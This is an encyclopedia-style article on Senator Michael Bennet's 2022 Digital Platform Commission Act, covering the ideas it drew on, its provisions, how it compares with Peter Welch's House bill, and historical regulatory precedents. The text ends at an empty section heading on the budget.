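# Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022

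## Oversight of digital platforms before the bill, and where the idea came from

The Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 (S. 4201) was a United States Senate bill to create a federal regulator for online platforms. Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, introduced it on 12 May 2022. It would have set up a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission with power to write rules for platforms, investigate them and penalise them. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced, and it never left the committee. LegiScan's legislation database lists no later action (*US SB4201*, 2022).

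Bennet defined a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary between users, or between users and sellers of goods and services. Social networks and online marketplaces are obvious examples. In May 2022, no federal agency was responsible for overseeing these services as a sector.

### Who oversaw platforms in 2022

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department handled most of the oversight of digital platforms before the bill. Both enforced antitrust law, and the FTC also enforced the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Justice Department had a major antitrust case against Google under way. These laws cover the whole economy, and the agencies applied them mostly case by case, identifying conduct that might be illegal and seeking a remedy against the company involved. Zakrzewski (2022), in *Senator to introduce bill giving Big Tech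 its own federal watchdog*, the Washington Post's report on the morning of the bill's introduction, called this approach reactive and sometimes far slower than the industry. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, had said that merger filings were straining its staff. President Biden had asked the FTC in July 2021 to write rules on data collection, but Zahn (2022), in *Senate bill would create federal watchdog for Big Tech*, found that progress remained limited.

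Bennet wanted platforms overseen by a body that was both an independent regulatory commission and a sector-specific regulator. An independent regulatory commission is a federal agency with several members who serve fixed terms, and with a cap on how many may belong to one party, to give it some independence from the president. The FTC is one, unlike the Justice Department. A sector-specific regulator oversees a single industry. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, is both, but its authority did not extend to platforms.

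Such agencies make policy mainly through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule that binds everyone it covers. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020) offered the FCC's number portability rules as a model in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.*, an early proposal for a platform regulator. Telephone customers used to lose their numbers when they changed carriers, which discouraged switching. From 2003 the FCC's rules let mobile subscribers keep their numbers, and carriers had to re-engineer networks and databases to make that possible. The rules bound every carrier without anyone first having to prove wrongdoing. An antitrust plaintiff would have had to prove that a particular carrier's refusal to release numbers was unlawful, and a win would have bound only that carrier.

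### Why 1996 counts as the last major law

According to Bennet's findings, quoted in *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* (Hendrix, 2022), the last law to "meaningfully regulate the technology or telecommunications sector" was the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The bill's 2023 version (U.S. Congress) explains in the same sentence that many of today's largest platforms did not exist until years later. Facebook, for example, began in 2004. Wheeler and colleagues made almost the same point in 2020 and added that the 1996 Act dealt mainly with networks.

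The Telecommunications Act of 1996 soon became outdated even for networks. *Telecommunications Act at 30* (2026), a memo for a congressional hearing, notes that Congress did not contemplate broadband internet service when it passed the law. The FCC classified broadband as a lightly regulated information service in 2002 and moved it into a stricter category in 2015. The long dispute over classification concerned the companies that sell internet connections, not the services people use those connections to reach.

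The finding depends on the word "meaningfully". The 1996 Act contained Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and Congress later passed statutes on online copyright claims (1998) and sex trafficking (2018) that changed what platforms could be held liable for. But none of these laws gave an agency continuing supervision of platforms, so Bennet's claim holds in that narrower sense.

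### Harold Feld's book

The idea of a dedicated regulator predates the bill by more than a decade. In *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, Feld (2019) traced it to the legal scholars Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale, who asked in 2008 whether the country needed a "Federal Search Commission". Feld, a senior vice president at the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, widened the question from search to platforms in general. Drawing on the history of communications law, he argued that when an industry becomes too important for general competition and consumer law to deal with, Congress creates an agency to supervise it, usually after self-regulation and state regulation have failed. This can take a long time. Congress first licensed radio in 1912 but did not create the FCC until 1934.

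Feld began by defining digital platforms, since a sector regulator needs to know what its sector includes. Under his definition, a digital platform is a service that people reach over the internet, with two or more sides, at least one of them open to the public. Members of that public side can play several roles, such as both making and consuming content. The platform therefore has strong network effects, meaning that each new user makes it more valuable to the rest.

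Feld then proposed a test for which platforms should face the heavier rules. Antitrust lawyers normally establish dominance by defining a market and measuring a firm's power within it. This is hard when a service is free to one group and sells access to that group to another. Feld instead used the "cost of exclusion", meaning how much a person or business would lose by being shut out of a platform. A shop that takes most of its orders through one marketplace, for example, would lose heavily. If the loss is large enough, the regulator should treat the platform as dominant. Feld expected most of his competition rules to apply only to dominant platforms, if at all. The rules included data portability (the right to take one's data to a rival), non-discrimination requirements and break-ups. He thought break-ups would be extremely difficult in practice and would have kept them as a last resort.

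Several of these ideas are recognisable in the Senate bill. According to the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022) from Senator Michael Bennet's office, the Commission could designate a "systemically important digital platform" for extra rules only if the platform was "open to the public on one side", and it could consider the harm a platform can do to a person by excluding them. Bennet also included data portability, as Feld had, and gave the Commission the purpose of promoting a "robust and competitive marketplace of ideas", a phrase close to the title of a section in Feld's executive summary.

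Bennet's bill changed the ideas it borrowed from Feld. Feld made openness to the public part of the definition of a platform, while the bill uses it to help identify the most important platforms. A high cost of exclusion was enough to establish dominance for Feld, but the bill makes exclusion one of five attributes that the Commission may consider. Feld also wanted consumer protection and content rules to cover small services, because the gunman who attacked a mosque in New Zealand had uploaded his video to many of them. Bennet left the websites of small businesses out of the bill's definition of a platform.

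In his 2019 book, Feld wrote that Congress must either greatly expand an existing agency or create a new one. He set out the pros and cons of three options: the FTC, the FCC and a "Digital Platform Commission", a name close to that of Bennet's agency. Zakrzewski credited Feld with proposing a new commission, though the book presented it as only one of the options.

Public Knowledge said on the day of introduction that the bill drew on regulatory concepts Feld had first articulated, and on advocacy by the group's staff and its former president, Gene Kimmelman. The overlap in wording makes this claim credible, even though an advocacy group has an incentive to claim credit for a senator's bill.

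### The 2020 proposal for a Digital Platform Agency

Kimmelman also wrote the 2020 paper, with Tom Wheeler and Phil Verveer, which Harvard's Shorenstein Center published that August. According to Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020), Kimmelman was a former antitrust counsel at the Justice Department, Wheeler a former chairman of the FCC, and Verveer a former FCC counsel. Wheeler had also written the foreword to Feld's book. Both proposals thus came from one small circle of communications lawyers and advocates, so their agreement should not count as two independent opinions.

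Wheeler and colleagues answered the question Feld had left open by proposing a new Digital Platform Agency. They argued that an existing agency would bring decades of precedent and habit to a new field, and that the FTC already had to oversee funeral homes, product labels and robocalls.

Much of the paper is about the limits of antitrust. Cases are slow. The government filed its complaint against American Express, in a case about a two-sided platform, in October 2010, and the Supreme Court decided it in June 2018. Antitrust also addresses privacy, hate speech and misinformation only incidentally. And judges are reluctant to order a dominant company to deal with its rivals, because someone must then set reasonable terms and supervise them for years. Phillip Areeda, an antitrust scholar and an influential critic of such orders, accepted that they may be practical where a regulator already exists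 to control the terms. If he was right, a platform agency would let antitrust courts use remedies that they now avoid, so regulation would partly support antitrust rather than replace it.

The proposed agency would have enforced two duties from the common law. A duty of care requires a business to foresee and limit the harm it causes, as railways had to when cinders from their engines set fire to barns. A duty to deal requires the provider of an essential service to serve everyone, as the only ferry across a river once had to. The agency would have applied these duties through "risk management", which meant identifying a harm and requiring companies to reduce it, without fixing their prices or prescribing their methods.

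The main novelty was the procedure for making codes of conduct. A Code Council, half from industry and half from the public, would have up to six months to study a problem and recommend a code. The agency would take public comments for up to three months and then adopt, reject or amend the code, which would be enforceable once adopted. The agency could also write rules by itself, which would give companies a reason to cooperate.

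Wheeler and colleagues had precedents for this. Sprinkler manufacturers and insurers met in Boston in 1895 to reconcile their standards, and the association they founded now publishes more than 275 codes and standards, many of which governments enforce. The electricity industry had voluntary reliability policies until the 2003 blackout, after which Congress made such standards mandatory. One of the three authors had helped write a consumer code for mobile carriers, and recalled that every company in the negotiations effectively had a veto.

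The analogy is weaker on the most important questions, because a dominant platform loses when its users can leave easily, whereas sprinkler makers and insurers all gain when the pipes fit. The paper quotes an economist saying that firms with the most data have little to gain from sharing it. On questions like data sharing, an industry council seems likely to stall, and the agency would have to return to ordinary rulemaking.

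Bennet took more of his bill's design from this paper than from Feld's book. The bill includes the paper's Code Council under the same name, with 18 members in three groups of six (platforms, public-interest and academic experts, technical experts). It also includes risk management, which Hendrix quoted from the bill's text, and the phrase "systemically important", which Wheeler and colleagues had taken from the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial regulation law that followed the 2008 crisis. They also wanted the agency to advise the antitrust authorities on mergers, and Bennet gave that advice "substantial weight". He raised the number of commissioners from three to five but kept the five-year terms and the limit on party membership. The paper's two common-law duties, which were meant to be the foundation of its whole scheme, are not among the seven purposes that Bennet's office listed for the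 Commission.

The Code Council is also hard to reconcile with Feld's views. He had argued that pressing platforms to write "voluntary" content codes was corrosive to democracy because it let Congress avoid hard decisions about speech. Wheeler and colleagues intended their codes to be enforceable and to deal mainly with market conduct. Bennet's Council could propose voluntary or enforceable codes to a Commission whose remit included harmful content.

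### Peter Welch's memo

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, separately championed the idea in the House. Jewish Insider's *Congress hears proposals to reform social media* (2020) reports that he raised the creation of a rule-making agency for platforms at an October 2020 House Intelligence Committee hearing on online conspiracy theories. No Republican member attended the hearing.

Welch raised the idea of a new agency again on 25 March 2021, when the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google testified at the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing published as *Disinformation Nation* (2021). Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg answered that such an agency "could be very effective and positive for helping out". Twitter's Jack Dorsey was open to it but wanted details, and Google's Sundar Pichai deferred to Congress. Zakrzewski reported that Welch sent committee members a memo that month proposing a separate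 agency. His follow-up letter to colleagues, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Vermont Rep. Peter Welch proposes new regulatory agency to oversee Big Tech*, said that social media companies change constantly and that "Congress can't keep up", but a dedicated body could.

Bennet made the same argument in his one-page summary, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022), where he complained of narrow, reactive fixes from Congress, but the resemblance ends there. Welch's outline, an agency with technology experts and the power to make and enforce rules, is too general to be the source of any particular clause in the Senate bill. Welch was also discussing social media, while Bennet's definition covers commerce as well. Welch's effort clearly led to a House bill with the same title, H.R. 7858, which he introduced on 19 May 2022, a week after Bennet introduced his.

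### The months before introduction

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal company documents in the autumn of 2021 and testified to a Senate panel that October. About a week later, senior House Democrats introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from personalised recommendations that cause harm, as PBS reported in *House hearing on social media reforms with Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen*. That bill would have changed the liability rules that courts apply. Public Knowledge, however, also counted Haugen among those whose recommendations pointed to a regulator.

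Early in 2022, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the leading antitrust bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Open App Markets Act, but neither had reached a vote on the Senate floor by May. The first would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Even passing both bills would not have addressed all of Bennet's concerns. His spokesperson told TechTarget that antitrust reform does nothing about biased or addictive algorithms, or about harmful content.

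Europe was moving faster than the United States. In April 2022 negotiators for the European Union's institutions reached political agreement on the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Bennet used this to argue for his bill. In his press release, *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), he named the EU alongside China as a competitor that would write the rules if the United States did not.

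Congress already had another plan for a platform regulator before it when Bennet proposed his. Earlier in 2022, House members had introduced the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, which, as Hendrix noted, would have created a bureau for platforms inside the FTC.

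## What the bill's text provides

Bennet's Senate bill would have created a separate agency instead of a bureau inside the FTC. Welch's House bill has a similar structure and much of the same wording, but it differs on mergers, penalties, consultation between agencies and appeals. Bennet's office called it "companion legislation" in June 2022, though that term usually means the texts match.

### The commissioners and their purposes

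The president would appoint five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and name one of them as chair. Each would serve for five years, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office mentions protections against conflicts of interest. Under the detailed rules in Welch's House bill, commissioners, staff and their immediate families could not work for or own shares in a company that the Commission significantly regulates, or any of its direct competitors. The Commission could waive this ban for an employee with a minimal interest, but never for a commissioner.

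The House bill has no rule of its own about the jobs commissioners take after leaving the commission. It also does not limit the president's power to remove them, so their independence would depend on their fixed terms and the cap on members from one party.

Both bills give the Commission seven purposes:

1. access to platforms for civic life, work and education
2. access to government services and public safety
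3. competition that benefits consumers, for example through lower prices
4. limits on how far a few companies can control essential digital infrastructure
5. a robust and competitive marketplace of ideas
6. protection of consumers from deceptive, unfair or abusive practices
7. algorithmic processes that are fair, transparent and safe.

Other powers refer back to this list. In the Senate bill, for example, the Commission would judge mergers against these purposes. Neither the House bill nor the Senate summary ranks the purposes, so the commissioners would have to decide which came first when they conflicted. A rule that made a large platform share data with its rivals would help competition, but it could expose users to abuse by a careless rival.

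The House bill also mentions the duty of care and the duty to deal, on which Wheeler and colleagues based their 2020 proposal. Both appear in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" statement and apply only where "relevant and practical".

The seventh purpose depends on the meaning of "algorithmic process". In the House bill, this is a computation, with or without machine learning, that determines which information a platform provides, recommends or withholds, and in what order or manner. The Senate summary has a similar, shorter definition, with advertising, social media posts and search results as examples. Neither definition requires a minimum level of complexity, so a feed that puts the newest posts first would arguably qualify. A program that writes new text fits less well, because both definitions are about presenting information to users. Bennet added content generation in his later version,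 the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023).

### Which services count as platforms

The bill's definition of a digital platform is broader than the word "intermediary" suggests. It includes online services that sell goods and services directly, so a large web shop that sold only its own stock would count.

The bill exempts three groups. The first is companies for which online sales are a trivial part of the business, such as a supermarket chain with a small web shop. Under the House bill, if the chain ran that shop through a separate subsidiary, only the shop would count as a platform.

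News organisations are also exempt. The House bill limits this exemption to entities whose main purpose is to deliver news they write, edit and report themselves, so a site that collects other publishers' articles would probably not qualify.

The last exemption is for small platform businesses, which the Small Business Administration would have six months to define. In the House bill, a systemically important platform cannot use this exemption, so the Commission could still regulate a service with few employees but a very large audience.

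### Testing the criteria for systemic importance

The Commission would have to designate a platform as systemically important if it is open to the public on one side, has significant engagement among users, does business mainly across state or national borders, and has a significant nationwide economic, social or political impact. The Commission would define that impact through a public rulemaking. It could consider a platform's influence on the spread of news, the harm a platform can do by excluding someone, its market power, its daily users, and how far businesses depend on it to reach customers.

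A large social network meets all four conditions easily. Anyone can join, and the bill's examples of engagement (private groups, public groups and shared posts) describe what people do there.

A marketplace such as Amazon's is harder to classify. It is open to shoppers, operates nationwide, and has many small sellers that depend on it, but shoppers deal mostly with sellers and rarely with each other. The House bill separates "users" from "entities offering goods and services". If sellers are not users, the Commission would have to count customer reviews and questions as engagement between users, since these are at least posts that other users can see. It could probably do so, because under the bill engagement "may take the form" of the listed examples, which leaves room for others.

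Search engines fit the label least well. Google Search has great influence over news, and many businesses depend on it, but its users do not normally see or contact one another, so on a plain reading it fails the engagement condition. This looks unintended, since both bills name search results in their definitions of an algorithmic process.

YouTube, which has comments and shared videos, would qualify as a systemically important platform. That would not make Google Search one, because both bills define a platform as an online service, not as the company that owns it. The Commission could still regulate Google Search under its general power to make rules for platforms, but it could not apply the rules it wrote specifically for systemically important platforms.

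### Six subjects for possible rules

Within six months, the Commission would have to decide whether to issue rules for systemically important platforms on six subjects:

1. data portability and interoperability, which means that different services can exchange data
2. algorithms that are fair, transparent and free of harmful or anticompetitive bias
3. transparency about terms of service, including content moderation policies
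4. regular public assessments of how harmful content spreads on the platform, and of what the platform is doing about it
5. disclosures that allow the Commission, outside auditors and trusted researchers to examine the platform
6. accessibility, for example for blind users.

The deadline applies only to deciding whether to make rules. The Commission could comply with this part of the bill by deciding against rules on all six subjects. If it decided to make rules on all six, it could take years to finish them. None of the six would let the Commission order a platform to remove a particular post, although the fourth is close enough to speech to invite First Amendment objections.

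In the House bill, the period is 180 days and starts once the Senate has confirmed three commissioners, which would be a tight schedule for a new agency. The Commission could not designate any platform until it had finished its rule defining nationwide impact, so it might have to decide on rules for designated platforms before it had designated any. The House bill also provides for input from the Code Council "as appropriate", but the Council could not vote on its first code until at least 180 days after work on it began.

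### How the Code Council would work

Hendrix reported from the Senate text that the chair of the Commission would appoint the Code Council's three groups of six for three-year terms. The House bill reserves at least three of the six industry seats for systemically important platforms or their associations. It also bars the other twelve members from working for or owning shares in a company that the Commission significantly regulates, though the Commission can waive this for minimal interests, so the technical experts would not normally be industry employees. If all 18 members voted and a simple majority decided, the six platform representatives would need four other votes to pass a recommendation and three to block one.

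Either the Commission or the Council could start work on a code. In the House bill, members of the public and platforms could also petition for one. The Council would gather comments, publish the factual record, and vote between 180 and 360 days after the process starts on whether to recommend the code. Wheeler and colleagues had proposed a limit of six months for their council, about the minimum in Bennet's bill.

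The next step is less clear. Bennet's office says the Commission must approve or reject the recommendation between 45 and 90 days after receiving it, but in the House bill, 45 to 90 days is the length of a public comment period. The Commission then studies the comments, decides whether to adopt, reject or modify the code, explains its decision and issues rules to carry it out. The House bill sets no deadline for these steps.

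Under the summary's version, the Commission would decide between 225 and 450 days after work began, or roughly seven to fifteen months. Under the House version, only the comment period would end in that time, and the decision could come much later.

The House version is probably closer to what Bennet's bill provided. His 2023 text also makes the 45 to 90 days a comment period, and Wheeler and colleagues had proposed up to three months of public comment at the same stage. Under either version, the Council could not bind anyone, and the Commission could bypass it by using the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

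### Investigations, research and complaints

The Commission could inquire into how a platform manages its business and demand the information it needs to do its work. It could also require systemically important platforms to file annual reports in a format it chose. The House bill specifically covers information about "data flows", and it lets the Commission collect information without the approval that agencies normally need from the White House budget office. Both bills let the Commission train volunteers to look for violations. In the House bill, these would be unpaid software engineers, data scientists and others with relevant skills.

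A research office with at least 20 employees would do its own studies and award grants to outside academics. A pilot programme would let approved researchers with no financial interest see platform data that the Commission had already collected, so their access would depend on how much data the Commission chose to demand. The House bill requires the Commission to keep users' identities from the public, but it does not explicitly ban showing identifiable data to the researchers.

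Anyone harmed by a platform could complain to the Commission or sue to enforce the law. If the platform satisfied the complaint, its liability for that violation would end. If not, the Commission would complete an investigation within six months and could order the platform to pay the complainant. The House bill would also allow complaints from those who had not suffered direct damage and let state attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents.

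The duty to investigate complaints could be a heavy burden on the Commission. Hendrix described investigation as optional, but the summary from Bennet's office uses the word "shall", as the House bill does. If one in 10,000 of a platform's 200 million American users complained in a year, the Commission would have to conduct 20,000 investigations of that platform alone, each with a six-month deadline, unless the platform settled some of the complaints first. The Commission would either need a very large complaints staff or have to close most cases after a brief look.

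### What a platform earning $100 billion could owe

The Senate bill allows the Commission to order a company to stop a violation or pay restitution. It also creates a civil penalty for platforms that knowingly break the law. The Commission would set the amount at whatever it thought necessary to deter future violations, but a platform's total penalties in a year could not exceed 15% of its global revenue from the previous year.

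For a platform with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty would be $15 billion. If a quarter of that revenue were profit, the maximum would equal three-fifths of the year's profit. The actual penalty could be much smaller, because the bill sets no minimum. A platform that broke a rule unknowingly would owe no civil penalty.

The House bill has separate fines for a systemically important platform that files its annual report late or fails to answer the Commission's questions. The fine is $10,000 a day for the first 30 days, or $300,000 in total. After that, the Commission sets an amount "for each subsequent day", which may not exceed 1% of the platform's global revenue for the previous year. Bennet's office lists no such fines for the Senate bill.

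The text does not make clear whether the 1% limit applies to the whole fine after the first month or to each day's fine. If the platform files its report 60 days late and the limit covers the whole period, the company owes at most $1 billion for the second month, plus the $300,000. If the limit applies daily, it could owe up to $30 billion for the same month. The wording allows this result, but a court would probably hesitate to accept a fine for late paperwork that is twice the Senate bill's yearly maximum for knowing violations.

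### Where the House bill differs

The most important difference concerns mergers. Under existing law, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large merger. Under Bennet's bill, the Commission would also receive a copy of this notice whenever a systemically important platform was involved. The Commission could then recommend for or against the deal, and the two antitrust agencies would have to give its view substantial weight. Hendrix quotes a clause that lets the agencies reject a deal that conflicts with the Commission's other purposes "even if the covered acquisition does not violate antitrust laws".

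The bill's merger clause would expand the powers of the FTC and the Justice Department more than those of the Commission, which could not stop a merger by itself. It is also unclear how the agencies would "reject" a merger, since today they normally have to persuade a court that the merger is illegal.

Under Welch's House bill, nobody could transfer a digital platform, or control of its operator, unless they applied to the Commission and it found that the deal served "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The burden would therefore fall on the companies. The Commission could attach conditions and exempt classes of platforms from review.

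This power is stronger than the one in Bennet's bill, but it does not cover every deal that his bill would. If a systemically important platform bought a chip maker, the Senate bill would give the Commission a say, provided the deal was large enough to require notice. The House bill would not, because the company being bought would not be a platform. The House bill's small-business exemption could also leave out some important targets. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012, and a company of that size might have been exempt, depending on how the Small Business Administration wrote the exemption.

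The House bill's penalties are much weaker. It has no general civil penalty, so it fines platforms only for late reports and unanswered questions. A platform that knowingly broke a rule on algorithms could face lawsuits and orders to compensate the people it harmed, but it would owe the government no fine. If a violation did a little harm to millions of people, few of them would bother to complain, and the platform might pay almost nothing.

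The bills also differ on how the Commission would work with other agencies. Both require it to sign agreements with the FCC, the FTC and the Justice Department on how to coordinate where their work overlaps. Bennet's bill also requires any agency investigating or regulating platforms to consult the Commission, and requires the Commission to consult that agency in its own work. The House bill has no such requirement, so coordination would depend on the agreements.

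The Senate bill would send appeals against the Commission's decisions to a federal district court, according to Bennet's office, while the House bill would send them directly to a federal court of appeals. Starting in a district court usually adds a stage, because the loser can then go to the court of appeals, and this would let a wealthy platform delay an order for longer. Bennet's 2023 text sends appeals to the courts of appeals, so either he changed the route or his office's 2022 summary was imprecise.

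### Forbearance, review and money

Both bills would let the Commission decline to regulate a platform or a class of platforms, and reverse that decision later. The House bill mentions size, revenue and market share as possible reasons. A platform could also petition for relief from a particular rule. If the Commission did not grant the petition within 18 months, the petition would lapse and the rule would stay in force, but the platform could file another petition.

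After five years, the president would set up an independent panel to assess the Commission and recommend whether it should continue. In the House bill, the president would choose two of the panel's ten members, and the party leaders in Congress would choose the rest. That bill requires a wait of at least five years but sets no deadline for creating the panel. If the panel recommended closing the Commission, Congress would still have to pass a law to do so.

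The Senate bill authorises $100 million for the 2023 fiscal year, rising to $500 million by 2027. The House bill specifies $200 million, $300 million and $450 million for the years in between, then $500 million a year until 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The bill would have allowed the Commission to impose penalties in the billions and write rules for most of the sector, but its text does not show whether the Commission would have done so. Commissioners could also have lawfully rejected all six sets of rules, exempted whole classes of platforms and set low penalties. The outcome would have depended on whom presidents appointed, how much money Congress provided and how the courts ruled.

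## Bennet's case for a new agency and the record of existing ones

Bennet left so much to future commissioners because he thought Congress was too slow to regulate platforms itself. He explained this most clearly in a June 2023 speech, quoted in *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023), from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet. He pointed out that senators do not debate whether to approve a new drug, because earlier Congresses knew they lacked the expertise and left such decisions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). His plan still required Congress to pass one law, though a very contentious one.

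### Why the FTC and the Justice Department were not enough

Senator Michael Bennet's office argued that the two agencies overseeing platforms in 2022 lacked expert staff and a "tech-oriented culture", that they had the whole economy to watch, and that existing statutes limited them to reacting to particular cases. On a podcast that June, Bennet said that without a new agency "we're going to be totally outrun" (*ICYMI*, Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2022).

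The complaint about statutes is overstated, because the FTC can write binding rules. However, since 1975 it has had to follow a slower procedure than most agencies for rules on unfair or deceptive practices. In August 2022, three months after Bennet introduced his bill, the FTC took the first formal step towards rules on commercial data collection. It had not proposed a rule by the time Lina Khan left in early 2025, so Bennet was largely right about the results. The staffing problem is easier to fix, and the FTC opened an Office of Technology in February 2023 without a new law.

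Bennet also argued that antitrust and consumer protection law do not cover disinformation, addiction or the decline of local journalism. This is mostly true, but a new agency would not necessarily cover them either. Most disinformation is lawful speech in the United States, and Congress cannot give a commission power over speech that Congress itself lacks under the First Amendment. None of the six subjects on which the Commission would have to consider rules deals with local journalism's advertising revenue or payments to publishers. The Commission could more easily address addictive design, since it could restrict a feature such as autoplay without judging the content of any post, though platforms would probably challenge that too.

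Bennet's warning about rules written by China and the EU is weaker than his other reasons, because an American commission would not have exempted American companies from European law. At most, it would have given the United States its own model to promote abroad.

Zakrzewski reported that Bennet was also motivated by disinformation he had seen through his work on the Senate Intelligence Committee and by the effects of social media on his own children. On the podcast he said he would like to start with mental health. In the 2023 speech he said that girls who used social media heavily reported depression at two to three times the rate of girls who used it rarely or never. That is a correlation, and Bennet accepted that social media was not the only cause. Neither of the 2022 bills required a rule specifically for children, but his 2023 bill required the Commission to establish an age-appropriate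 design code.

### Checking the precedents

Like Feld, Bennet argued from the history of earlier agencies. His office's first example was the FDA, created in 1906 after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in the meatpacking industry.

In 1906 Congress passed two laws, which President Theodore Roosevelt signed on the same day, but it did not create a new agency. The Meat Inspection Act, which dealt with the conditions Sinclair described, gave inspection to the Department of Agriculture, which still inspects meat. The Pure Food and Drug Act banned adulterated and misbranded products and left enforcement largely to the Bureau of Chemistry, an existing office in the same department. In 1927 the bureau's regulatory work moved to a separate agency, which took the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930. Until 1938, manufacturers could sell a new drug without first showing that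 it was safe.

In 1906, the year to which the FDA itself traces its history, Congress gave new powers to an existing office. That is closer to the rival plan for a platform bureau inside the FTC than to Bennet's plan.

The other precedents vary in how well they fit:

- **Federal Communications Commission (1934).** Congress merged the Federal Radio Commission with the Interstate Commerce Commission's authority over telephones and telegraphs. The FCC was a new body, but most of its work was not new.
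- **Securities and Exchange Commission (1934).** The FTC administered the Securities Act of 1933 for its first year, and then Congress gave the job to a new commission. This is the closest match to Bennet's plan.
- **Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2010).** Congress gathered powers from seven agencies into one, but put a single director in charge instead of a commission.

Bennet also said in his speech that "a commission" writes the safety guidelines for airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration writes them, and it is a Department of Transportation agency led by a single administrator rather than a commission.

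These examples show that Congress often delegates the regulation of technical industries to specialists. They give less support to the five-member form, and none of them shows that the specialists did a good job. Evidence of that has to come from the agencies' results. In a famous success for the FDA, its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s, which spared the United States most of the birth defects that the drug caused in Europe.

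### The Interstate Commerce Commission and regulatory capture

Bennet also mentioned railroads but did not name the agency Congress created to regulate them, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). The ICC, founded in 1887, was the first modern independent regulatory commission. Congress abolished it in 1995.

The ICC is the standard example of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Farmers and other shippers had wanted protection from unfair railroad rates. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to get the commission abolished. He reasoned that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, but that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Congress later strengthened the ICC and in 1935 extended its authority to trucking. New trucking companies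 then needed the ICC's permission to enter the business, and existing carriers could object. Congress removed most of these controls in 1980.

George Stigler turned such cases into a general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few large companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each consumer loses only a little, so the companies put far more effort into influencing the regulator. Stigler expected industries to seek regulation when it would keep out competitors. As evidence, he showed that American states in the 1930s tended to set stricter truck weight limits where railroads had more to lose from trucking competition.

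Platforms fit this theory in some ways. A rule requiring audits and annual risk reports would cost a small social network a far larger share of its revenue than it would cost Facebook. The Commission would also deal with the same few companies every day, whereas the FTC deals with thousands. Zakrzewski reported that some critics expected such a body to be more susceptible to the industry's influence for this or similar reasons.

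The ICC's history is a good reason to build in safeguards, but it does not show that every sector regulator will end up the same way. The ICC did much of its damage by controlling prices and entry, and Bennet's Commission would not license platforms or set their prices. His bill would also let the Commission tailor rules to a platform's size and exempt small businesses, though a captured agency could use the same flexibility to favour large platforms. Capture is also hard to prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars often inferred it merely because a rule benefited an industry, and that capture is usually a matter of degree.

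### How closely the bill follows the FCC's statute

In 2023 Bennet called his plan "an FCC for digital platforms". The description was almost literal, since large parts of Welch's House bill repeat the Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC, with "digital platform" in place of "common carrier". The clearest examples are the complaint clauses in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, but the copying extends well beyond them.

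| Subject | Communications Act | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | "Public interest, convenience, and necessity" governs licences and their transfer | The same phrase governs all regulation of platforms and their transfer |
| Complaints (section 208) | The FCC has five months to conclude certain investigations | The Commission has 180 days |
| Management (section 218) | The FCC may inquire into how carriers run their business and demand full information | The same power, with "data flows" added |
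| Forbearance petitions (section 160) | A petition succeeds if the FCC does not deny it within a year, or 15 months with an extension | A petition lapses if the Commission does not grant it within 18 months, or 21 with an extension |
| Volunteer monitors (section 154) | Amateur radio operators may help to detect violations on the air | Software engineers, data scientists and others may help to detect violations online |

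Welch's drafters left the stray word "licensee" in the House bill, which does not license anyone. One clause requires the Commission to send its investigation reports to any "digital platform or licensee" named in a complaint.

Borrowing this language has practical advantages. Courts and lawyers have decades of experience with it, and the Commission could adapt the FCC's method of handling many complaints. The FCC forwards most consumer complaints to the company for a reply and reserves its court-like procedure for people who file a formal complaint. A similar approach would reduce the burden of the Commission's duty to investigate.

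Some of the language fits platforms poorly. The deadline for complaints applies to investigations into whether a "charge, classification, regulation, or practice" is lawful, which are terms from telephone rate regulation. A volunteer outside Facebook cannot see how it ranks posts, whereas amateur radio operators can hear a violation with an ordinary receiver. The public interest standard raises a deeper problem. Broadcasters use scarce public airwaves under a government licence, and the Supreme Court has relied on that scarcity to allow more regulation of broadcasting than of newspapers, but in 1997 it refused to extend that reasoning to the internet.

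Under the Communications Act, a person with a complaint must choose between the FCC and a court, but Welch's House bill does not require a choice. His more important change reverses the default on forbearance petitions, which are granted under the Act if the FCC does not act by the deadline. In 2006 the FCC's four commissioners split evenly on a petition from Verizon, and the company won relief for some of its broadband services because the deadline passed. Under the House bill, the same deadlock would have left the rules in force. But the FCC can forbear only after finding that a rule is unnecessary to protect consumers, among other conditions, and the House bill has no such test.

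### The budget and Lori Trahan's alternative

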